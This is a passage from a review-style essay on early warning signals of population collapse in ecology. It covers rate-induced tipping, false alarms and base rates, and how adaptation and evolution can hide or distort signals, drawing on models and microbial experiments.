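Even when recovery slows, measuring it takes time. An observer has to follow the population through many recoveries from small disturbances while the pressure on it stays nearly constant. In the logistic example, the return rate is m = 1 − h. If the removal rate h rises by v per unit of time, the population reaches its threshold after m/v time units. One recovery takes about 1/m time units, so there is time for roughly m²/v recoveries.

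The signal is strongest near the threshold, when there is least time left to measure it. With v = 0.001, a population at m = 0.5 has time to recover about 250 times before it reaches the threshold, and one at m = 0.1 has time to recover 10 times. If the pressure rises ten times as fast, these numbers fall to 25 and 1.

Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated a harvested stock that collapses at a fold. They varied how quickly the stock responded to change and analysed 2,500 observations before each collapse. Autocorrelation or standard deviation rose significantly (in the statistical sense) in about 95% of runs with fast-responding stocks, but in only about 40% of runs with stocks that responded at a fifth of that speed. The slow stocks went through fewer recoveries in the same number of observations, so their return rates were harder to estimate.

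The team then kept the stock's response fast and varied how quickly harvesting increased. At the slowest rate, every run gave a significant signal. When harvesting increased eight times as fast, only 60% to 70% of runs did, partly because the stock collapsed sooner and left fewer observations.

In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) found that how the speed of rising pressure affects the signals also depends on when monitoring begins. When they analysed whole simulated records up to the collapse, a slow rise generally gave stronger signals because the records were longer. When they used only the last 240 time points, a fast rise gave stronger signals because the population hardly changed in that time under slow pressure. They think the fixed-length record is closer to what conservation managers face today, since managers have data from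 the start of monitoring to the present and do not know when a collapse might come.

Van der Bolt and colleagues note that in slow systems, a population past its tipping point may decline so gradually that managers can still save it by reducing the pressure. But managers would have to notice the decline and agree to act, and a weak signal makes both harder.

### Rate-induced collapse

In the simulations above, the pressure eventually passed a tipping point. In rate-induced collapse, conditions change too fast for a population to keep up, even though the population could have persisted under any of those conditions if they had arrived slowly.

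A hypothetical forest fills a belt of suitable climate 50 km wide. The belt moves north by 500 metres a year, but the trees can spread only 200 metres a year and die wherever the belt has passed. The forest loses 300 metres of width a year and is gone in under 170 years, although the belt is still 50 km wide. If the belt moved only 200 metres a year, the forest would survive.

Inside the belt, the trees recover from small disturbances as fast as before, so a forester monitoring a plot there would see no critical slowing down, but a map of the whole forest would show that it was shrinking. Boettiger and colleagues say that slowing should not be expected before sudden shifts caused by large, rapid changes in outside conditions. Van der Bolt and colleagues describe a less drastic case from the early Holocene, after the last ice age, when the climate changed faster than some species could spread.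 Some of these species took thousands of years to reach the new limits of their range.

### Signals without a tipping point

Kéfi and colleagues had already found the signals in populations that declined smoothly without a threshold. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) argue in *Illusions of Criticality* that the signals can appear even in a system that is not losing stability.

Their argument concerns non-normal systems, in which one component strongly affects another but is only weakly affected in return. A small disturbance to the first component can cause a large temporary swing in the second before both settle down. In the simplest version of the model, the first component acts on the second with strength κ, and the second acts on the first with strength 1/κ. The long-run recovery rates do not depend on κ, so changing κ does not move the system closer to a threshold.

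However, the fluctuations do depend on κ. If the two long-run recovery rates are 1 and 3, raising κ from 1 to 10 makes the variance of the second component about 13 times as large. Its fluctuations also take longer to fade, which raises its autocorrelation. An ecologist who counted only this component could easily conclude that the system was about to collapse.

Troude and colleagues say that nearly all real systems are non-normal to some degree and that such false alarms are probably more common than real thresholds. The first claim is mathematically sound, but the second depends on how uneven the interactions are. With the recovery rates above, a disturbance grows in the way they describe only if κ exceeds about 3.7. Their evidence from real data comes from brain recordings during epileptic seizures, so it does not show how often this happens in wild populations.

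### Tests on lakes and birds

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes. They first looked for past transitions in each lake's total plant plankton and total animal plankton. To count as a tipping point, a change had to be abrupt, coincide with a break in the plankton's relationship to temperature and nutrients, and show signs of two alternative states and hysteresis. Only four of the eighteen records qualified. Several other lakes changed abruptly in ways that did not fit a fold bifurcation.

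The researchers then tested whether the signals could distinguish 44 series that were approaching a transition from 242 that were not. The best method combined several plankton series and recalculated its indicators with each new observation. It had an estimated 59% chance of classifying a series correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true figure could be 50%, which the researchers treated as equivalent to guessing. The usual moving-window method, applied to one yearly series at a time, was right only 29% of the time. These figures may overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers chose the data processing that worked best on lakes known to have changed.

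A method that never raised an alarm would have been right about 242 of the 286 series, so overall accuracy can be misleading. The team also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions. One version recognised 92% of approaching transitions in monthly data but only 20% of the safe series, so it raised false alarms for the other 80%. Another version, using rescaled data, recognised 77% of the safe series but only 12% of the transitions.

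The lake study tested the signals without detailed knowledge of each lake. O'Brien and colleagues treated individual kinds of plankton as if each could reveal a change in the whole community, but the predator model suggests that many could not. They also inferred the type of each transition from observations alone and call their classifications a best guess. Someone who knew which species to watch might do better, but most managers don't have the lake model they would need to identify those species.

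*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* covers two forest birds, the Hawaiʻi creeper and the Hawaiʻi ʻākepa. Other researchers had argued that both began to decline around 2000, when an introduced competitor became more common. The study tested annual population estimates from 1987 to 2012 for increases in variance, autocorrelation and skewness, both over the whole period and before 2000. No indicator had a Kendall's τ above 0.43. The creeper's autocorrelation rose with a six-year window, but this result did not hold with the longer window.

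There may have been no signal because the birds were not approaching a collapse, but the record was too short to rule out a substantial change. The longest window in the study, 13 years, contains only 12 pairs of consecutive years. By the formula used earlier for the yeast, an autocorrelation of 0.61 estimated from 12 pairs has a standard error of about 0.23, so even a rise to 0.87 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Counting errors were also large, and the statistical model that corrected for them could have smoothed away a real signal. Nobody knew what would happen to the birds next, so the result can't be counted as a missed collapse or a correct all-clear.

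### Resilience rather than forecasts

Defenders of the signals can reply that they were never meant as certain forecasts. Van der Bolt and colleagues call variance and autocorrelation "dynamical indicators of resilience", using "resilience" to mean how quickly a system recovers. They accept that a loss of resilience can serve as a warning only under limited conditions, and cite a suggestion to drop the term "early warning signal" in this context. Marten Scheffer, one of the three, was the lead author of a 2009 paper that helped establish the field.

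This is a fair answer to some of the failures. A chance shock or a sudden change in climate can destroy a population that was recovering well, and no measure of recovery could have predicted that. Slower recovery also matters to a manager even if there is no tipping point. O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from lake data and recommend measures of stability that do not depend on an approaching threshold.

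Treating the indicators as measures of resilience rather than forecasts doesn't help when they measure resilience badly. In the predator model, the predator counts did not show that the system was losing resilience. With a short record or a slowly changing population, the estimates may be too uncertain to show a change in recovery. Managers also have to decide when a change in an indicator is large enough to justify closing a fishery or moving animals, so they will use it as a forecast whatever it is called.

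### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a signal detects 80% of impending collapses and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe populations. If an agency monitors 1,000 populations and 5% of them are near collapse, the signal will detect 40 of the 50 in danger and raise false alarms for 190 of the 950 that are safe. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, will be correct.

The signal is still informative. An alarm raises the chance that a population is near collapse from 5% to 17%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3%. If half the populations were near collapse, as they might be in a laboratory experiment, 80% of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right when only 5% of populations are near collapse, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4% without any more collapses being missed.

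Whether a 17% chance is worth acting on depends on the costs. If the response always works and costs the same each time, responding to every alarm pays off when a collapse would cost at least 5.75 times as much as a response. An extra survey might easily meet that test, while closing a fishery might not. Boettiger and colleagues point out that an observer can miss fewer collapses by accepting more false alarms, and that the right balance depends on what each mistake costs.

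Estimating the false alarm rate requires populations that did not collapse, but much of the early evidence for warning signals came from records of past collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings showed that choosing cases this way can also make the signals look better than they are. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. Even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match, innocent people can make up a large share of the matches when there are enough of them to choose from.

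Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations with an Allee effect under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point. Over a long enough time, 266 of them still fell by chance below the size at which they tend to shrink, and died out. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulated populations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance usually goes through a quick run of losses. Each count in that run is close to the one before and far from the average, so both indicators rise.

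Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the alarm each population was still above its unstable size and more likely to recover than to die out. The historical record contains the few populations that died out, while the many that dipped and recovered go unnoticed. When they fitted an explicit model of an approaching fold to the same 266 records, it gave no false alarms, though they caution that such models are not immune to this selection bias. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias because researchers count every population they started, including those that survived.

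## How could adaptation hide or distort the signals?

Adaptation can mask an early warning signal, meaning weaken, delay or distort it, in four ways. First, adaptation may offset the pressure on a population, so that the signals hardly change while the population uses up its capacity to adapt. Second, it may move the tipping point while an observer is still collecting data. Third, the evolving trait may drift slowly up and down, adding its own fluctuations to the population counts. Fourth, evolution may itself drive the population to collapse, with little change in outside conditions.

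### Keeping pace with the pressure

A population can adapt only if its members differ in heritable ways. If a lake warms and some fish inherit a better tolerance for heat, those fish leave more young and the average tolerance rises. In the usual mathematical models, the speed of this change depends on the strength of selection and on the genetic variance, which measures how much individuals differ because of their genes.

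Suppose the ideal heat tolerance for the lake rises by 0.05 units a generation, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between the average fish and that ideal each generation. The gap settles at 0.5 units, because a tenth of that is 0.05, the amount the ideal rises. If the growth margin would be 0.5 with no gap, and a gap of L units reduces it by 0.8L², the margin then stays at 0.3. The lake keeps getting warmer, but the return rate, variance and autocorrelation don't change.

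Suppose the fish now lose half their genetic variance, perhaps because a run of bad years has killed the rarer types. Selection then closes only a twentieth of the gap each generation, so the gap starts to grow towards 1 unit. The margin reaches zero about 17 generations later. Before the loss, the counts looked like those of a population with a margin of 0.3 in a lake that wasn't warming. They contained no information about how much genetic variance was left, although measurements of heat tolerance might have shown that the fish were changing.

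### When adaptation runs out

Adaptation may offset only part of the pressure. In an invented example, a population's growth margin starts at 0.5, and the pressure cuts it by 0.02 a generation. Without adaptation, the population collapses at generation 25. Adaptation offsets 0.015 of this cut each generation until generation 40, when the useful genetic variance runs out.

The table assumes logistic growth and shocks of constant size, so the margin equals the return rate and the variance is inversely proportional to the margin. The table shows the variance as a multiple of its starting value.

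| Generation | Margin without adaptation | Variance without adaptation | Margin with adaptation | Variance with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 0 | Collapse | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 40 | — | — | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| 50 | — | — | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| 55 | — | — | 0 | Collapse |

At generation 40, the adapting population's margin is 0.3 and its variance has risen by a factor of only 1.67. The margin now falls by 0.02 a generation, so the population has 15 generations left. An observer who extends the trend from the first 40 generations, when the margin fell by 0.005 a generation, will expect the population to last another 60.

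The variance at generation 40 still accurately measures the adapting population's present stability. The population recovers from a small disturbance exactly as fast as the other population did at generation 10, when that population had the same margin and 15 generations left. The forecast fails because it assumes that the margin will keep falling at its past rate.

New data would correct the forecast only slowly. At generation 50, when only five generations remain, two thirds of a 30-generation moving window would still come from the time when adaptation was working. The variance measured in that window would be at most about 1.9 times its starting value, whereas the formula gives five times for the population's current margin.

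Someone who also measured the pressure could tell how much of it was being offset. If the pressure was cutting the margin by 0.02 a generation, but the margin fell by only 0.005, something was offsetting the other 0.015. They still wouldn't know how long the offset would last, but they could give a range for when the margin would run out, from 15 generations if the offset stopped at once to 60 if it continued. For a fishery, this would mean keeping records of fishing effort as well as estimates of the stock.

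Adaptation postponed the collapse here from generation 25 to generation 55, so a manager who knew about it would have had 30 more generations to reduce the pressure.

### Genetic variance, plasticity and reproductive rate

Baruah, Clements and Ozgul (2019), in *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines*, modelled a population and one of its traits together as the environment gradually worsened. They wanted to know how factors such as reproductive rate, genetic variation and plasticity affect a population's stability and the chance of detecting a decline. Plasticity is an individual's response to its surroundings without any genetic change, as when a plant grows smaller leaves in a dry year.

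Mathematical analysis and simulations both showed that ecological and evolutionary factors changed the strength of signals from population numbers and from the trait, and combining the two kinds of signal improved the prediction of declines. This is direct evidence, within a model, that the same indicator can be stronger in one population than in another because the two reproduce and evolve differently.

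We can use the logistic model's formulas to estimate which way each factor should affect signals from population counts. These expectations are not findings of Baruah, Clements and Ozgul, and a more realistic population might behave differently.

More genetic variance should weaken the signal at any given date, because it speeds up adaptation and slows the fall in the margin. In the invented population, if adaptation offsets the fall by 0.010 a generation, the signal, measured as variance, would be 1.67 times its starting value at generation 20. With an offset of 0.015, it would be 1.25 times. But the slower decline gives an observer more time to collect data.

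Adaptation that offsets part of the pressure slows the net decline, as would a slower rise in pressure. In simulations by Clements and Ozgul, which did not include adaptation, a slower rise weakened the signals in records of equal length but generally strengthened them in whole records. The exception was the trend in the standard deviation before a transcritical bifurcation, which hardly depended on how fast the pressure rose. Adaptation might therefore weaken the signals for a manager who has only the last twenty counts, but strengthen them for one who has the whole record.

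Plasticity should delay the signals more than weaken them. It can offset pressure within a single generation, up to some limit, but it isn't heritable, so it doesn't count as adaptation. If plasticity could offset a total of 0.1 in the invented population, and nothing else offset any pressure, the margin would stay at 0.5 for the first five generations. It would then fall by the full 0.02 a generation, and the population would collapse at generation 30 instead of 25. The signals would be flat at first and then rise as steeply as they would without plasticity.

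A higher reproductive rate should also weaken the signal at a given level of pressure, but in this case the weaker signal correctly reflects that the population is in less danger. In the earlier logistic example, where the reproductive rate was 1, the variance rose fivefold as the removal rate went from 0.5 to 0.9. With a reproductive rate of 2, the return rate falls only from 1.5 to 1.1, and the variance rises by about a third.

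### A tipping point that moves

Adaptation can make it wrong to judge a population's safety by how far the pressure on it is from a known tipping point. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, showed how this happens in a model of a population with an Allee effect.

In the model, birth rates are highest when a trait matches the environment and fall as the environment moves away from it. For example, an animal might have fewer young the further the temperature is from the one that suits it. The trait can evolve to follow the environment, but individuals that keep up their fertility this way also have a higher death rate.

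Without genetic variance, the population collapsed when environmental stress passed 1.95 on the model's scale. With genetic variance, the tipping point rose to 2.2. It rose no further because adaptation also reduced survival. In a version of the model where that reduction was a tenth as large, evolution raised the tipping point from 1.95 to 5.19. At every level of stress, evolution also allowed the population to lose more of its members and still recover.

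Chaparro-Pedraza found the same pattern in two other models, one of a predator that feeds on prey of different ages and one of a shallow lake where water plants compete with algae. In each case, the species that evolved was the one that does well under low stress. If its competitor or its prey had evolved instead, the tipping point might have moved the other way.

A moving tipping point is a bigger problem for someone who relies on previously measured thresholds than for someone who watches the signals. In the simple Allee model, the tipping point is initially at a removal rate of 1. Suppose the removal rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while adaptation raises the peak growth per head from 1 to 1.1. The stable size stays at 66% of capacity, and the recovery rate rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.92. A researcher who had located the tipping point earlier, as the yeast researchers did with theirs, would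 think the population was about to collapse, but its recovery rate would correctly show that it was not.

Dakos, Matthews and colleagues drew attention to the general problem in *Ecosystem tipping points in an evolving world* (2019). Later modellers took from this work the idea that evolution could delay or hasten a collapse. Records of real collapses are of limited help in deciding between the two because, as Chaparro-Pedraza notes, they rarely include data on the organisms' traits.

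### When conditions change faster than the trait

Evolution also made the speed of change matter in Chaparro-Pedraza's model. A population without genetic variance collapsed once stress passed 1.95, no matter how quickly stress rose. An evolving population could survive or collapse at a final stress level between 1.95 and 2.2, depending on the speed of the rise. It survived when stress rose to 2 over 100 days but collapsed when the same rise took 50 days, because it had too little time to adapt.

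The tipping point depends on the population's current average trait. If stress rises slowly, the trait evolves fast enough to keep the tipping point above the stress level, but if stress rises quickly, it passes the tipping point and the population collapses. High genetic variance prevented this collapse even under fast change, although the protection was weaker when the final stress level was higher.

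In the version with the smaller penalty for adapting, some of these collapses were temporary. The population fell to very low numbers, but its trait kept evolving, and the population eventually grew back while the stress stayed at its maximum. Real populations might not recover, because a very small one can die out by chance before it has adapted.

Evolution can also prevent rate-induced collapse when the population has no second stable state to fall into. In *The rate of environmental change as an important driver across scales*, Synodinos, Karnatak and colleagues describe a model of a consumer and its food species in an environment that supports less and less of the food species. A stable state in which both species survive exists throughout. If the environment changes slowly, numbers follow this state with a short delay. Above a critical speed, the food species crashes to extremely low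 numbers and stays there for a long time before it recovers.

Feudel, Vanselow and Halekotte (2021), in *Evolutionary rescue can prevent rate-induced tipping in predator-prey systems*, added rapid evolution to a predator–prey model with this kind of collapse. Evolution could save the population, but only if the population had large genetic variation. Two populations of similar size facing the same rate of change could therefore have different fates if one had much more genetic variation.

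It isn't clear how often this applies to a single population. Synodinos and colleagues found only 22 studies that tested the effect of the speed of change. Abrupt responses were more common in communities of several species than in single populations, but with 30 cases in all, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The signals might behave differently in these two kinds of collapse. In Chaparro-Pedraza's model, stress passes a tipping point for the population's current trait, so recovery should slow down beforehand, though perhaps too briefly to measure. A population that collapses because it cannot follow a moving stable state, like the forest whose climate belt moved too fast, may show no slowing at all. Chaparro-Pedraza reports thresholds, population sizes and traits, but not variance or autocorrelation, so the slowdown expected in this model still needs testing. A modeller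 could test for it by adding random shocks to the simulation and running it with and without genetic variance.

### Slow swings in the trait

The trait can also move back and forth instead of in one direction, which affects the counts even when the population is in no danger. Imbert, Poggiale and Gauduchon (2024), in *Intra-specific diversity and adaptation modify regime shifts dynamics under environmental change*, cite a laboratory plankton experiment as an example. Grazing animals ate the vulnerable algae, so resistant algae spread. The grazers then declined for lack of food, the vulnerable algae grew back, and the cycle started again.

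A slowly changing trait can mislead an observer by producing long-lasting fluctuations in population counts, which are what the observer is looking for. Suppose a population's stable size depends on a trait that drifts a little above and below its average. The counts then contain quick fluctuations from ordinary shocks and slow ones from the trait.

Suppose a population's counts combine quick fluctuations caused by shocks with slow ones caused by changes in a trait, and that the two are independent and have the same variance. If the population recovers from shocks at a rate of 0.5 per time step, the quick fluctuations have an autocorrelation of 0.61. If deviations in the trait die away at a rate of 0.02, the slow fluctuations have an autocorrelation of 0.98. The autocorrelation of the counts is the average of these, about 0.79. An observer unaware of the trait would calculate a return rate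 of 0.23, less than half the true rate. If the trait started to fluctuate partway through the record, both variance and autocorrelation would rise, and the observer would probably raise a false alarm.

The same fluctuations can also hide a real loss of stability. Suppose the trait has been fluctuating all along, and the return rate then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Without the trait fluctuations, the variance would rise by 67% and the autocorrelation would go from 0.61 to 0.74. With them, the variance of the counts rises by only 33% and the autocorrelation goes from 0.79 to 0.83. Changes that small would be hard to detect in most field records.

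Detrending can remove the slow fluctuations if the trait changes much more slowly than the population recovers. It works less well if the two happen at similar speeds, which is likely in microbes and other fast-evolving organisms. It also works less well near a tipping point, because the population recovers more slowly there.

### Evolution as the cause of collapse

Natural selection favours traits that help individuals leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if those traits harm the population. Imbert and colleagues modelled this in a prey species whose body size can evolve. Larger animals compete better with other members of their species and are safer from predators, but they reproduce more slowly.

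The number of prey, N, changes as

dN/dt = (r − αN)N − aBN²/(1 + aN²)

Here r is the growth rate at low density, α is the strength of competition, B is the predation pressure and a determines how easily predators catch prey. Because of the squared terms, predators take few prey when prey are scarce and can take only a limited number when prey are abundant. The prey can therefore be stable at either a high or a low density at some levels of predation. A collapse in this model is a drop from high to low density, not extinction. Both r and a decrease as body size increases.

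In one simulation, the population collapsed even though predation stayed constant. At high density, animals met many competitors and predators, so selection favoured larger bodies. Larger animals reproduced more slowly, and eventually the population could no longer maintain its high density and dropped to a low one. Encounters were then rarer, so selection favoured smaller bodies and body size evolved back down. This took longer than the increase, because the model assumes that small populations produce fewer mutations and so evolve more slowly. Eventually the population jumped back to high density, and the cycle repeated.

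When predation rises, evolution might delay a collapse or bring it forward, and Imbert and colleagues suggest that which happens depends on what selection acts on. If more predation thins out the prey and reduces competition, individuals can put more into reproduction, which helps the population stay at high density. If selection instead favours resistance to predators, and resistant individuals have fewer offspring, the population may collapse earlier than it would without evolution. A fast change in predation leaves less time for evolution to have either effect.

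Genetic diversity did not always protect the population either. In another version of the model, which followed the full range of body sizes, high diversity combined with a highly variable environment made the population collapse at lower predation. Storms and other bad events killed the rare types most often, and a more diverse population had more rare types. Chaparro-Pedraza and Feudel and colleagues found that more genetic variation made populations safer, but their populations had to follow a changing environment, where diversity provides the types that will be needed next. Imbert and colleagues add that selection could reduce the harm from diversity, and that the balance between these effects depends on the values chosen for the model.

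These simulations show when collapses happen but not whether the usual signals would precede them. The version with storms adds them as a steady extra death rate, so it has no random fluctuations from which to calculate a variance. In a version with random births and deaths, Imbert and colleagues found flickering, with the population jumping between high and low density at intermediate predation. But they had switched evolution off for that test, so it does not show how evolution affects flickering.

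Evolution can also complete a collapse long after the change that started it. In a model of a species that grows up in a nursery habitat and moves to another habitat at a certain size, a fall in the adult death rate first causes the population to cycle. The lower death rate also favours individuals that move at a smaller size. As the size at which they move evolves, the cycles die down and numbers return almost to their old level. Much later, this size passes a tipping point, and the population abruptly drops in the nursery and increases in the adult habitat.

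The total population hardly changes, so only the nursery collapses. But anyone monitoring the nursery would have seen fluctuations shrink for a long time before the drop, which is the opposite of the expected warning. The variance might rise again close to the tipping point, but by then the observer might well have concluded that the population was stable. They would also have trouble finding the cause, since the death rate changed long before the drop and then stayed constant.

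In other cases, a collapse caused by evolution should produce the usual signals. In the simple Allee model with the removal rate fixed at 0.9, selection for strong competitors that reproduce slowly might lower the peak growth per head from 1 to 0.92. The return rate would then fall from 0.83 to 0.31, and the variance would rise by a factor of about 2.7 if the size of the shocks stayed constant. The population collapses when the peak growth per head falls to 0.9.

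In this case, the signals are hard to believe. Removal has not changed, so an ecologist looking for a growing outside pressure will not find one and may dismiss the rise as a false alarm. Comparing the population with a reference population may not help, because a similar population under the same constant conditions could be evolving in the same way. Variance would then rise in both, and the ecologist might blame a run of hot summers while both populations were heading for collapse.

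## What have experiments on evolving populations shown?

Experiments have shown that evolution can move a tipping point in either direction, and that it can make a population much easier to destroy while its numbers barely change. But no published experiment appears to have tested masking directly, by comparing warning signals in populations that could evolve with those in populations that could not.

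### Yeast and *E. coli* over 4,000 generations

In 2024, Chris Blake, Mike McDonald and colleagues at Monash University in Australia published what they call the first experimental evidence that tipping points can evolve. They kept yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* together for 4,000 generations, according to the university's press release, *Evolution's role in ecosystem stability and tipping points*.

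*E. coli* and yeast competed for the same food and did not coexist easily at first. *Stuck in the middle with you* reports that *E. coli* drove the yeast extinct in 58 of the first 60 populations within six weeks. The researchers founded new populations from the two that remained, and eight weeks later both species were still present in 4 of 60. Over the following generations, the pairs evolved a stable balance that they reached quickly from a wide range of starting mixtures. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* (de Scally and McDonald, 2025) reports that this balance depended on changes in both species. Pairing an evolved species with the other's ancestor disrupted the coexistence.

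The team froze samples of the original community and later revived them so they could compare ancestors and descendants directly. In an article for Monash Lens, the researchers say they exposed both communities to a range of environmental stresses and observed when each stayed stable and when it collapsed. Collapse here probably means that the two species stopped coexisting, not that both died out.

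Communities that had evolved together in benign conditions collapsed under less stress than their ancestors. According to the press release, this was because the evolved species competed more with each other. When the researchers evolved the community under stress, the species became able to coexist in much harsher conditions, so the tipping point moved further away. The team also built a mathematical model in which changes in competition, stress resistance and growth rate could move the tipping point.

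The greater sensitivity to stress had no effect until conditions worsened, so an observer might not notice it before then. In an invented example, an ancestral and an evolved community both have a return rate of 0.5 per day in benign conditions. Each unit of stress lowers the rate by 0.05 in the ancestral community and by 0.08 in the evolved one, so they collapse at 10 and 6.25 units of stress, respectively. Without stress, they recover equally fast and fluctuate equally widely. The signals differ only once stress begins to rise. At 5 units, the return rates are 0.25 and 0.10.

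The press release and the article give the direction of the shifts but not their size, and neither mentions recovery rates or variance. The experiment therefore supports the models in which evolution moves a tipping point, but it doesn't show whether the warning signals would have shifted with it.

The researchers caution that more complex ecosystems need further study. *Evolution induced state shifts in a long-term microbial community experiment* describes a four-year experiment with 23 species of bacteria, so such changes may not be limited to pairs of species. Evolving apart from a partner species can also be harmful. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, the bacterium *Lactobacillus plantarum* lost its ability to grow alongside yeast after evolving separately from it.

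### Cooperators and cheaters

Evolution can weaken a population within days if the harmful type is already present. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed cooperator and cheater yeast, the two kinds that Chen and colleagues later called producers and parasites. The difference between the strains is heritable, so a change in the share of cooperators is evolution, even though it comes from competition between existing strains and not from new mutations.

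Selection favours different strains at different densities. In a sparse culture there is little shared sugar, so cooperators grow faster because they keep a small part of the sugar they produce. In a dense culture, cheaters grow faster and become a larger fraction of the population. With fewer cooperators, the culture produces less sugar and its density falls, which favours cooperators again.

Sanchez and Gore followed 60 mixed cultures for five days, or about 50 generations, diluting them 667-fold each day. Density and the share of cooperators each seemed to change erratically, but when plotted against each other they followed spirals towards a point where both strains coexisted. Cultures that started with too few cells died out even though selection was increasing their share of cooperators, because the increase was too slow to save them.

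A pure culture of cooperators settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre. A mixed culture settled at about 57,800, 3% lower, even though only 8.6% of its cells were cooperators. The density of cooperators in the mixed culture was therefore about a twelfth of that in the pure culture.

Sanchez and Gore then diluted some cultures 32,000-fold for one day. All six pure cultures recovered, and all six mixed ones went extinct. After repeating the test with shocks of ten different strengths, they concluded that the mixed cultures were about five times less resilient. The total number of cells would have given almost no sign of this difference.

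More of the mixed cultures also survived when conditions worsened in stages. When the researchers raised the daily dilution from 667 to 1,739 in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When they first held it at 1,333 for ten days, all six survived. Pure cultures survived both treatments. As in Chaparro-Pedraza's model, the populations needed time to adapt. In the mixed cultures, this meant time for the share of cooperators to rise.

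Cheaters can also make a population collapse completely, as Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) found with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in *Putting theory to the test*. In other conditions, a collapse can help cooperators return. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, using engineered bacteria whose shared product let them survive a lethal stress. The effect depended on how the population was spread out in space.

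Sanchez and Gore did not measure variance or autocorrelation, but Chen and colleagues later did so in mixed cultures. Autocorrelation and return time failed as warning signals there when each strain was measured separately, although both had risen clearly in producers grown alone. This comparison between cultures with and without a changing mix of heritable types is the closest to a direct test of masking.

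This evidence is only indirect. The pure and mixed cultures came from separate experiments, and Chen and colleagues had a fairly small sample. The two strains also interact like a host and a parasite, and two such species could produce the same cycles and weak autocorrelation without evolving.

### When two types cancel each other out

The clearest experimental example of evolution hiding fluctuations comes from algae and rotifers, microscopic animals that eat the algae. *Challenges for Complex Microbial Ecosystems* describes cultures in which the number of rotifers fluctuated greatly while the number of algae stayed almost constant. The researchers say that without prior knowledge, they would have concluded that the rotifers did not eat the algae.

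Their model suggests an explanation. Some algae were better defended against rotifers than others, and as the number of rotifers changed, one type increased by about as much as the other decreased. The total hardly changed, so counting all the algae together would hide most of the change in the two types. For example, if each type has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is −0.95, the total has a variance of only 0.1.

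The algae results show that evolution can suppress the variance of a population's total numbers, at least when the population contains types that replace one another. But the algae were not approaching a known tipping point. Near one, both types might recover slowly from the same shocks and decline together, in which case their fluctuations would no longer cancel out.

### Did the classic experiments leave room for evolution?

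The classic experiments on warning signals were mostly too short for new mutations to have much effect. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues measured fluctuations in yeast cultures for five days. At a dilution factor of 1,400, the yeast doubled about 52 times in that period, not counting doublings while the cultures settled.

Whether 52 generations is enough depends partly on how much the cells differed at the start. Sanchez and Gore derived their cooperators from BY4741, a standard laboratory strain. A later study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, reports essentially the same strain for the system that Dai and colleagues introduced. A culture grown from one laboratory strain begins with little heritable variation, so it can adapt only after useful mutations arise.

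A rough calculation suggests that five days would usually be too short for a mutant to become common in Sanchez and Gore's pure cultures. These held about 12 million cells, of which about 18,000 went into each day's fresh medium. Suppose one of those 18,000 is a mutant whose descendants increase by 10% more per generation than the other cells. They would make up less than 1% of the culture after five days (52 generations) and reach half after about ten days (103 generations). A culture might contain several copies of a mutant at the start, which would shorten this time, but usually not to five days.

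It is less clear whether evolution affected the experiment by Dai, Korolev and Gore in which dilution rose by 10% a day. The culture had to double about 200 times over the 21 days. By then, a mutant with an advantage of only 5% could make up half the culture. If it grew better under heavy dilution, it might have postponed the collapse and affected the signals.

Other yeast experiments suggest that 200 generations is near the borderline for a favoured type to spread through a population. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* sampled a population at generations 335 and 1,000 because a favoured type had just finished taking over at those times. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* grew BY4741 in sucrose for 200 generations. As the title indicates, cooperation spread when cells kept more of the shared sugar for themselves. Such a change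 would make each cell less dependent on its neighbours, which could weaken the Allee effect and move the fold.

Evolution could also harm a culture of pure producers in a long experiment. A cell that lost the gene for the sucrose enzyme would become a cheater, and its descendants could spread if the culture were dense. Sanchez and Gore's results suggest that the culture would then become less resilient, even though its population would hardly shrink.

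The water fleas had only about eight generations between the first signals and the threshold. That is too few for new mutations to matter much, but selection could still act on existing genetic differences, unless the founders were all genetically identical. For example, if half the animals belonged to a type that left 30% more offspring per generation than the rest, that type would make up about 89% of the population after eight generations.

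| Experiment | Time | Generations | Room for evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water fleas, first signals to threshold | 110 days | About 8 | Only among types already present |
| Yeast at a fixed dilution factor of 1,400 | 5 days | About 52 | Very little from new mutations |
| Yeast, dilution rising daily | 21 days | About 200 | New mutants could become common |
| Cooperators and cheaters | 5 days | About 50 | Large shifts between the two strains |
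| Yeast and *E. coli* | 400 days | 4,000 | Repeated adaptation in both species |

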